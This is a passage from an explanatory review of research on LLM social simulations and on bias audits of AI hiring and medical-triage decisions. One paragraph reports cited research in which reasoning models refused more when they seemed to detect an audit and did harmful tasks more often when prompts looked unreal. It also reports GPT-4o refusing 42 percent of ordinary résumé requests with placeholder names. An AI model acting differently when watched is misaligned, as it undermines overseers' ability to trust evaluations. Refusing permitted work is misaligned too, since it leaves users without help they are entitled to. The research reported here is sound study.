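Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the receiver mildly disagrees with a message, with *h* at −0.3. If the speaker is from the receiver's own group, the result is 0.2, which counts as agreement and increases trust. If the same message comes from the other group, the result is −0.8 and trust falls, even though the group label has nothing to do with the question.

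The outcome depends on the strength of the bias and the share of agents that have it. Four kinds of population emerged:

| Bias | Whom agents trust | How opinions divide |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, very weak or very rare | Agents they agree with | Into two camps unrelated to the labels |
| Toward the in-group, in most or all agents | Their own group | Into two camps that largely match the groups |
| Strong and toward the in-group, but with many unbiased agents | Their own group | Into camps unrelated to the labels |
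| Toward the out-group and common | The other group | Into no consistent camps |

The first row shows that polarization doesn't require group bias. Chance differences at the start are enough, because agents trust those who agree with them and then learn more from them. In the third row, the unbiased agents keep the opinion camps from lining up with the groups. This state was stable. Extending the simulation from 500 to a million interactions per pair of agents raised the alignment between opinions and groups only from 0.033 to 0.034. Alignment was 0.597 in a population where every agent had a weaker bias.

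An audit of one agent could estimate *b*, but predicting which of these states a population would reach also requires knowing how many other agents are biased. The theory is still some way from describing real systems, as the simulated agents were simple programs rather than language models. When the researchers tested the update rules on a language model, its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements and its trust in 86.0 percent of 712. They did not test the group bias on it or run a population of such models.

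The theory also assumes that *b* is fixed, but in Chen's experiments favoritism depended on what the agents had seen. An agent like GPT-6 Astra would start with a *b* of zero, which could become positive or negative under its group's influence. A population of such agents could therefore move from one row of the table to another as they copied each other.

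## What simulated societies can and cannot show about people

Many researchers run groups of agents to learn about people. In a simulation, they can try out events that nobody could arrange in a real population, then repeat them with one thing changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have used the AgentSociety platform to study the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane.

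Showing that a simulation's results apply to people requires evidence from outside the simulation, which researchers have often gone without. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 35 simulation papers, found that 15 tested their simulations only by whether the agents seemed believable. This is a weak test because language models are trained largely to write plausible text. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that practical settings, such as the order in which agents act and what they know at the start, can dominate the results.

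### Six criteria

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a much larger audit of 576 studies in 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria. Each percentage is the share of studies that met a criterion, among those that reported enough detail to judge.

- Profile (85.4 percent): agents need different backgrounds, personalities or roles. Identical copies of a model may agree simply because they are copies.
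- Interaction (92.6 percent): one agent's actions have to affect what another agent sees. Telling a single agent that ten peers chose option A doesn't count, because the peers don't exist.
- Memory (83.5 percent): agents have to carry information from one round to the next, as people do when they hear a rumor and later repeat it.
- Minimal-Control (46.7 percent): the prompt must not push agents toward the behavior that the study is looking for.
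- Unawareness (37.7 percent): a model must not be able to work out the purpose of the experiment from its instructions.
- Realism (36.1 percent): researchers have to compare the outcome with data on real people, and not only with a theory of how people behave.

91.1 percent of the studies failed at least one criterion and 2.4 percent met all six. The rest reported too little information to judge.

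The figure for Minimal-Control is only approximate, because six language models judged the prompts and often disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28.0 percent of the studies as passing, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73.1 percent as passing. The models also tended to count an assigned personality as steering, which human judges did not. The Realism criterion is less open to interpretation, and almost two thirds of the studies failed it.

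### Recognizing the experiment

To test Unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified its purpose in 65.2 percent of cases. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o had done so in 50.8 percent. The pilot used a different set of studies, so newer models may not account for the whole increase.

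Still, we would expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model knows more about published experiments and needs fewer hints to identify one. It may then produce the textbook result because it knows what the researcher expects, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected in the naming game. People can do this too. In a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, the effect of interest appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But a researcher can recruit people who have never heard of Asch, while nearly every language model has read about his work. The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, written before the experiments took place. (Such a model would presumably also have old-fashioned views.)

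A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. In the audit of twelve small open models, Bin Tareaf found that recognition did not predict behavior in any of the games. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested the effect of naming the experiment in the prompt. When the prompt presented Asch's line comparison as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the majority's. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. Recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show that the result is false.

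Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is a more direct test. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting an offer, and so did better by rejecting anything lower. Only one of the twelve models reliably rejected these lower offers. Qwen3-32B, for example, rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so it lost points by using roughly the cutoff found in studies of people.

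### Repeating five studies

The PIMMUR auditors also repeated five studies with the suspected flaws removed. One of these studies had reported that agents show humanlike confirmation bias when fake news spreads. In the repeat, 30 GPT-3.5 agents talked with one another for 20 rounds, and two of them started with a false story. The original prompt told the agents that people often show confirmation bias and that they should "demonstrate a similar tendency". On average, 56.1 percent of the agents believed the story at the end with this instruction, compared with 32.8 percent without it.

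The original result therefore partly reflected whether the model follows instructions. The auditors write that belief convergence "largely collapsed", but this overstates the change, since a third of the agents still believed the story.

Another study had found that relationships among agents follow balance theory, which holds that groups of three tend toward stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, each agent saw a list of who liked whom and chose whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The models recognized the theory, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. In the new version, agents with distinct personalities had to infer the relationships from conversation and describe them in their own words. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent. An agent with two friends who disliked each other usually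 noticed the tension but stayed friends with both.

This is good evidence that the wording of the original prompts produced much of the balance. Hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 points on its own, while adding interaction alone made almost no difference. But balance may not have vanished. If every relationship has to be mutual, only 5 of the 64 possible starting arrangements are balanced, or 8 percent, which is well below the remaining 34.4 percent. The new version also used a program to classify the agents' descriptions as positive or negative. If that program misread one description in ten, it would get all six in a group right only 53 percent of the time, which would make many balanced groups look unbalanced.

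Two more results weakened. Agents passing a message along a chain distorted it faster when the prompt no longer told them to be as accurate as possible. Agents also followed a majority less often when they had to learn its opinion through conversation instead of from a vote count. Conversation may be a weaker signal than a vote count, so this drop doesn't prove that the original conformity was an artifact.

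The fifth result survived. In the original study, agents joining a network could see how many friends everyone had, and a few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest. The same pattern appeared when newcomers couldn't see these numbers and instead talked to other agents before choosing friends. A study can fail several criteria and still reach a conclusion that holds up. The auditors picked five studies with known flaws, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 576 would change.

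### The right total from the wrong parts

A simulation may match human data for the wrong reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which more than 600 people held fixed positions in a network. In each round, every player made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbors. In each pair of neighbors, two cooperators earned 7 points each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. Two defectors earned nothing. The agents saw the choices as "green" and "brown", which made the game harder to recognize.

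Llama 4 came closest of nine open models to the human level of cooperation, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. Cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as with people. The table shows the average cooperation rate and the spread, which is the standard deviation of individual players' rates in percentage points. Each player had four neighbors in the grid and between 2 and 16 in the uneven network.

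| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbors | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbors | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbors | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' averages were within 10 points of the human ones, but in three of the four conditions the agents differed from each other much less than people did. Comparing averages misses this difference, because a group of ten people who always cooperate and ten who never do has the same average cooperation rate, about 50 percent, as twenty people who toss a coin every round.

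The agents also followed different rules from people. People's choices depended on how many neighbors had cooperated in the previous round and on what they themselves had done. After defecting in the fixed grid, agents responded to their neighbors' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the results closer to the human data but did not make the agents' rules match people's.

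An invented example shows why the rules behind people's and agents' behavior matter. Let *f* be the share of neighbors who cooperated in the last round. Suppose people cooperate with probability 0.2 + 0.5*f*, while agents cooperate with probability 0.6 − 0.5*f*. Both populations settle at 40 percent cooperation, because putting 0.4 into either formula gives 0.4. Suppose a campaign then raises cooperation among someone's neighbors to 80 percent. A person would cooperate with probability 0.6, but an agent would cooperate with probability 0.2, so a government that tested the campaign on agents would wrongly conclude that it reduces cooperation.

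*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that a collective pattern doesn't identify the rule behind it, and proposes changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect. Bin Tareaf's audit took a similar approach with a game in which four players can contribute to a shared pool. Human groups start by giving about half their points and give less over time. Eight of eleven models matched the human starting point, but none matched the final round, and seven gave more as the game went on. Contributions rise when people can spend points to punish those who give too little, but the same option lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may do better.

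### The case for simulation

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept many of these criticisms but think researchers can overcome them. They list five problems: too little variety, errors about particular groups, answers slanted to please the user, poor performance in unfamiliar situations, and alienness. Alienness is their term for a model matching human behavior through a process unlike a human one. The mismatched rules in the cooperation game would be an example.

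The best evidence for simulating people with language models comes from a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 scored 91 percent on a measure of how well the predicted effects tracked the real ones, while ordinary people scored 84 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 82 percent, and two versions of GPT-3 did far worse.

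Greater capability helped in these experiments, where GPT-4 had to forecast how people would respond. A forecaster can know what an experiment is about, whereas recognizing the experiment is mainly a problem when a model has to play an unsuspecting participant. For this reason, Anthis and colleagues recommend asking models for expert predictions more often. But the result is weak support for simulated societies, because predicting how individuals respond to a message is a different task from simulating a group whose members influence one another.

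Anthis and colleagues consider current models good enough for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a later study of people can catch the mistakes, as it can with simulated survey respondents. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations this way, to revise experiments rather than replace participants. Simulating a whole study that would be impossible with people, such as a test of a national policy, is among the hardest uses. Anthis and colleagues suggest checking parts of such a simulation with smaller studies of people.

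### Matching the checks to the claim

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose stricter checks for stronger claims, with the strictest for policy advice. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A study that claims to explain why something happens should also vary features such as the agents' memory and the rules of interaction.

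*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a choice as trivial as the format of a persona can greatly change how simulated agents behave. Two copies of GPT-5.2, each given the persona of a strategic player, played a ten-round game of cooperation and defection. They cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a descriptive bulleted list. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of only 27.1 points, so the interaction between the two copies amplified the effect. In DeepSeek-V3.2, interaction reduced the effect, and no two persona formats differed by more than 7.7 points, so a researcher who tested only that model might conclude that format hardly matters.

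The researchers suggest a five-step procedure: state the claim, choose what to vary, decide in advance which results would still support the claim, report what changed, and narrow the claim to fit. How to interpret a change depends on whether it is relevant to the claim. If an echo chamber forms only when agents start with many like-minded contacts, the claim should be limited to such networks. If it forms only when the personas are written as bullet points, the result is probably weak evidence about echo chambers.

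In Bin Tareaf's audit, only 8 of 71 changes to the simulation's format had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 changes to its content. But one of the eight, swapping the order of the two possible actions, lowered cooperation in Qwen3-14B by 58 points, which would be hard to predict without testing.

As some critics point out, robustness alone doesn't make a model's behavior evidence about people, because a model can behave unlike people under every prompt. Bin Tareaf therefore grades findings on three levels and reserves the highest for those whose effects are also about as large as in human data and appear to arise in the same way as in people. After 9,115 runs, no finding reached that level, and only the formation of conventions reached the middle one.

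### When agents are the subject

The PIMMUR criteria don't apply to research that is only about how groups of models behave. A company that uses several agents to review loan applications needs to know whether they copy one another's mistakes, even if people would not do so.

Such a study must still resemble its subject, which is now the deployed system instead of human society. The company should test the exact prompts it will use, since rewriting a persona as bullet points could change the outcome. The agents may also still recognize that they are being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* cites research in which reasoning models refused more requests when they appeared to detect an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized a prompt as unreal. Agents that look fair in an obvious test may therefore behave differently with real applicants.

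## Bias in decisions about job applicants and patients

Employers and hospitals have begun to use language models to screen applicants and help sort patients. Researchers test these decisions for bias with paired audits like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, giving the models applications or patient records that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership.

In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 pairs of job applications. One application in each pair has a name that Americans tend to associate with White people (a White-coded name), and the other has a Black-coded name. The model accepts both applications in 400 pairs and rejects both in 540. It accepts only the White-coded one in 35 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 25. The acceptance rates are therefore 43.5 and 42.5 percent, a gap of 1 percentage point. Pairs that get the same answer twice cancel out, so

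gap = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded application succeeds, *c* is the number in which only the Black-coded one does, and *N* is the total number of pairs.

A gap this small could be due to chance. The usual check is McNemar's test, which calculates (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*). Here it gives 81/60, or 1.35. If the names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so 1.35 is very weak evidence of bias. With 10,000 pairs and the same proportions, the result would be 16.3, which would be strong evidence. Audits therefore need many pairs to detect a gap of one point.

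A yes-or-no audit can also miss a bias if the model accepts nearly everyone. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on résumés for jobs in India. One of them, MiniMax-M3, shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. When they asked for a score out of 100 instead, removing the qualifications lowered the average from 72 to 59.5.

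### Order and ties

Some audits show the model several candidates at once and ask it to choose or rank them. The order of the candidates can matter more than their names. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the names, and picks the first one 80 percent of the time, whatever the names. If the White-coded name comes first in 60 of the pairs, it wins 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 56 times. The audit would report a 12-point gap even though the model has no racial bias. Showing every pair in both orders removes this error.

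A candidate can lose because of the order in which a model sees the résumés. In Roy and colleagues' study, two of the four models picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found in *Fragile preferences* that models tended to favor the first candidate when all the candidates were strong and later ones when they were all weak. In the three older models they tested on résumés, these order effects were mostly larger than any gender bias.

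The order of the candidates may only break a tie, or it may override the model's real preference. To find out which, Yin and colleagues raise the temperature so that the model's answers vary, then ask the same question many times in both orders. If each candidate wins about half the time, the model was probably indifferent. If one wins clearly more often, the model had a preference that the order was overriding.

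Allowing ties creates a different problem, because a tie may not show how a model treats race. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four applications that were identical except for the race suggested by the name. The models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. When asked later what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

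Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also built groups of four applications of different quality, in which each race's names appeared equally often at every quality level and in every place in the list. The models labeled only 2 percent of these groups as fairness tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance, but an audit that ignored order could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of race or gender.

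### The reversal in hiring audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan audited fourteen models, showing them one application at a time to avoid order effects. They modeled the audit on a field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. In the field experiment, the callback rate within the same employer was 1.6 percentage points higher for White-coded names than for Black-coded ones.

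Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applications for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The gender comparison used 48,048 pairs. They told each model that it was a hiring manager and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows ten of the models. Positive gaps favor White-coded or men's names, and negative gaps favor Black-coded or women's names. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after a correction for testing many models.

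| Model | Release | "Yes" rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
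| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-coded names and men. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White-coded names, and seven favored Black-coded ones even after the correction. Gao and colleagues tested twelve of the later models on gender, and none significantly favored men.

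GPT-3.5's race gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the comparison is less informative than it looks because GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of applications. White-coded names therefore got only about 2 percent more callbacks than Black-coded names, though Black-coded names got about a quarter more rejections. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were rare, so a gap of 3.2 points meant 50 percent more callbacks for White-coded names.

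Gao and colleagues also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggest a common cause. But the correlation, about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, falls to about zero without GPT-3.5. Later models tend to favor both women and Black candidates, but a model that strongly favors one group doesn't necessarily favor the other.

Names can still affect individual applicants when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applications in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they canceled out. Some of them may be random, since the setting that Gao and colleagues used to make answers repeatable doesn't guarantee identical answers every time. GPT-oss-120b said yes to 13 percent of applications in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the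 prompt was the same, which also suggests some instability.

### How firm the reversal is

The evidence for the earlier half of the reversal comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, and other audits of that model got different results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it favored women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. So it is uncertain how biased the models of 2023 were, or in which direction.

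An older result is often cited as evidence that AI hiring tools favor White men. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job's. Using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions, they found that the models significantly favored White-coded names in 85.1 percent of tests and women's names in only 11.1 percent. The models favored Black-coded names in 8.6 percent, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

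These percentages are the share of tests that favored a group, not the size of its advantage, so 85.1 percent can't be compared with a gap of 2.12 points. Wilson and Caliskan's models were also built for search rather than conversation, so the difference in results between them and Gao's later models may come from the type of model as much as from its age.

The most recent models may show little remaining bias in simple tests. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, acceptance rates for White- and Black-coded names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Black-coded names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage remained significant after correction. The study could still have missed some bias in rankings, especially in lending and triage, where the test was less sensitive. It used only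 twelve basic profiles for each kind of decision.

### Race and gender together

An audit that measures race and gender bias separately can miss a group that does badly. An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names and qualifications assigned at random. On average, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points lower than White candidates. But Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men, while Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men and White women 0.22 points higher.

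Average differences of a third of a point on a 100-point scale can affect which candidates pass. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that 6 in every 100 candidates lost five points each. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely.

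*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the same researchers' article on the later published version, extends the result to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favored women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. This seriously limits the reversal, because a model could favor Black candidates on average by favoring Black women while still scoring Black men below White men. Gao and colleagues' race gaps average over men and women, so they can't rule this out.

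### Japan and India

Most of these audits use American names and jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold about 11 percent of management positions. The researchers converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models rate them in Japanese, under twelve men's and twelve women's names.

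Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, and only Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference. The models also rated women higher on how well they would fit into a Japanese workplace. A model that reproduced the historical pattern of Japanese hiring would probably have rated them lower. But the résumés came from American applicants, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them, so the test doesn't fully represent Japanese careers.

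The evidence on caste bias in India is mixed. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues reported a test in which they gave the same résumés either surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, or other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between the two groups, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-oss-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". In other cases, the résumé with the protected group's surname scored higher. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, so they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

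Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jinal Zaveri and Avni Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Another study from the same year changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Models may be less able than Indian recruiters to infer caste from names. If so, a null result would be weak evidence of how models treat applicants whose caste is clear from other details.

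### Realistic job details

Most audits use short prompts with little information about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with such prompts, which included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

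With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, consistently favoring Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described a job at Meta. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The effect of adding realistic details was hard to predict. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap came back when the researchers added the top-10-percent rule. When An and colleagues added full job postings to GPT-3.5's prompts, the results changed little. Still, an employer can't assume that a model will treat applicants equally just because it did so in a simpler test. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is also limited evidence about newer models, because the prompts in that study contained no company details.

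In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

### Favorable decisions and stereotyped associations

A model can make stereotyped associations and still decide in favor of the group they disadvantage. A preference for Black candidates or women is therefore compatible with the word association test, in which GPT-4 assigned pleasant words to "white" and office words to the name Ben.

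Suppose a stereotype lowers a candidate's score by 2 points, while a tendency learned in post-training raises it by 3 when the model detects that the candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group. Together, they raise the score by 1 point. In a task where the learned tendency doesn't apply, such as assigning words to names, only the stereotype affects the result. An audit of the final decision measures only the sum of the two effects, not the size of each.

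Some evidence suggests that models respond favorably to some indirect signs of race but not others. In Hofmann's study of dialect, models described Black people favorably when asked directly but assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on résumés with a mention of a college alumni group, several models still favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

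### Explanations for the reversal

The leading explanation is that post-training overcorrects for bias in the training text. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well, since their race gap went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and close to zero in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies first overcorrected and then improved their methods. But GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, so the cause would have to be a change in post-training methods. The two Llama models came out four months apart, yet one had a gap of −3.01 points and the other −0.16. None of these audits tested base models, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

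The prompt's language about fairness is unlikely to be the main cause of the preference, although the prompt clearly affects how large the gap is. When Karvonen and Marks deleted all statements about diversity from the description of Meta, the gaps stayed about the same size. Gao and colleagues found the preference even though their prompts had no instructions against discrimination.

Another possibility is that models recognize the audit and try to look fair. This is plausible when a model sees four identical applications side by side. It is less likely to explain Gao and colleagues' results, because they showed only one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to explain the purpose of single applications in their own words, none of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias.

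Finally, the models may be reacting to something else about the names, such as the social class they suggest. Yin and colleagues found that models favored some names over others even after accounting for the gender and race the names signal. Names can't be the whole explanation, though, because Karvonen and Marks found the same preference when a college was the only sign of race. A college can also signal class and prestige, but the preference shrank when the researchers edited the model's internal representation of race.

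### Patients

In medicine, researchers can run a paired audit by changing a patient's description while keeping the symptoms and test results the same. For a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, varying details such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers, or roughly six per model for each version of a case.

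*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes results in which the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified the differences.

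It is harder to tell which group a bias favors in medicine than in hiring, because a recommendation for urgent care could lead to faster treatment or to an unnecessary procedure. The imaging result is easier to interpret, since a scan that is useful for a rich patient should be just as useful for a poor one with the same symptoms.

Explicit labels may also make these effects larger. Doctors don't usually note a patient's sexual orientation in an emergency record unless they think it matters, so a model might treat the label as a medical clue. Vohra and Ravikiran signaled race only through names and found that triage ratings for White- and Black-coded patients differed by just 0.003 points on a five-point scale. They also used newer models and far fewer cases, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the label. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that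 Omar's team plans to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effect.

A model can also influence care without recommending anything. In a study published in 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the real care records of 617 older people from a local authority in London, swapped the gender in each, and had language models summarize both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries.

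Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's, with more frequent use of words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". From the same notes, it could describe a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and a woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the genders. If a council relies partly on such summaries to decide how much help people get, women could receive less care than men with the same needs. Rickman measured the language of the summaries but not the care that followed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

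### What reduces the bias

Researchers have tested three main remedies for hiring decisions. The first two rows of the table come from Hoffstedde and colleagues' study in Japan and the third from Karvonen and Marks. The rows use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore name and gender | 0.162 of 10 points, favoring women | 0.137 |
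| Removing names | 0.139 of 10 points, favoring women | 0.004 |
| Editing the model's internal activity | Up to 11 percentage points, favoring Black candidates | Below 2.5 |

The instruction had no significant effect in Japan, although it told the models not to infer gender from the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, which all seemed sufficient in simple prompts but failed once the prompt included realistic details. An instruction is easy to add, but an employer would have to test it with the exact prompt and model it plans to use.

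Removing names eliminated nearly all the measured bias because the name was the only difference between the men's and women's résumés, so without it the model received the same text twice. This remedy may work less well on real résumés, which contain other signs of gender and race, such as colleges, clubs and gaps in employment. When a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 percent of requests.

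Karvonen and Marks's method leaves the résumé as it is and changes how the model processes it. They gave the model many prompts that differed in the race or gender of the person described, and found the direction in its internal activity that best separated the groups' averages. They then moved every position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. If *v* is the model's current activity, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *m* is the midpoint, they replace

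*v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the position along the direction. In an invented example, résumés with White-coded names average 4 and those with Black-coded names average 2, so the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.2 and another at 1.9 both move to 3, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Activation capping, used to keep a model close to its Assistant persona, only limits how far the activity can go in one direction. This method gives every résumé the same value.

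The researchers found the directions using simple invented scenarios, but the method also worked on real résumés, and even when a college was the only clue to race. Gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point. Scores on a broad test of knowledge dropped by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In unbiased settings, the share of candidates that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

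This remedy worked best of the three in a realistic test, but an employer can use it only with access to the model's internals. That rules out most commercial models unless the company that runs them applies the method itself. Karvonen and Marks also tested it only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women. Each additional group would need its own direction, which someone would have to think to look for.

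Step-by-step reasoning is easier to use, but the evidence that it reduces bias is weaker. In what they call an exploratory test, Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning in two models, and the slight advantage for Black-coded names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, reasoning stopped helping once the employer became more selective.

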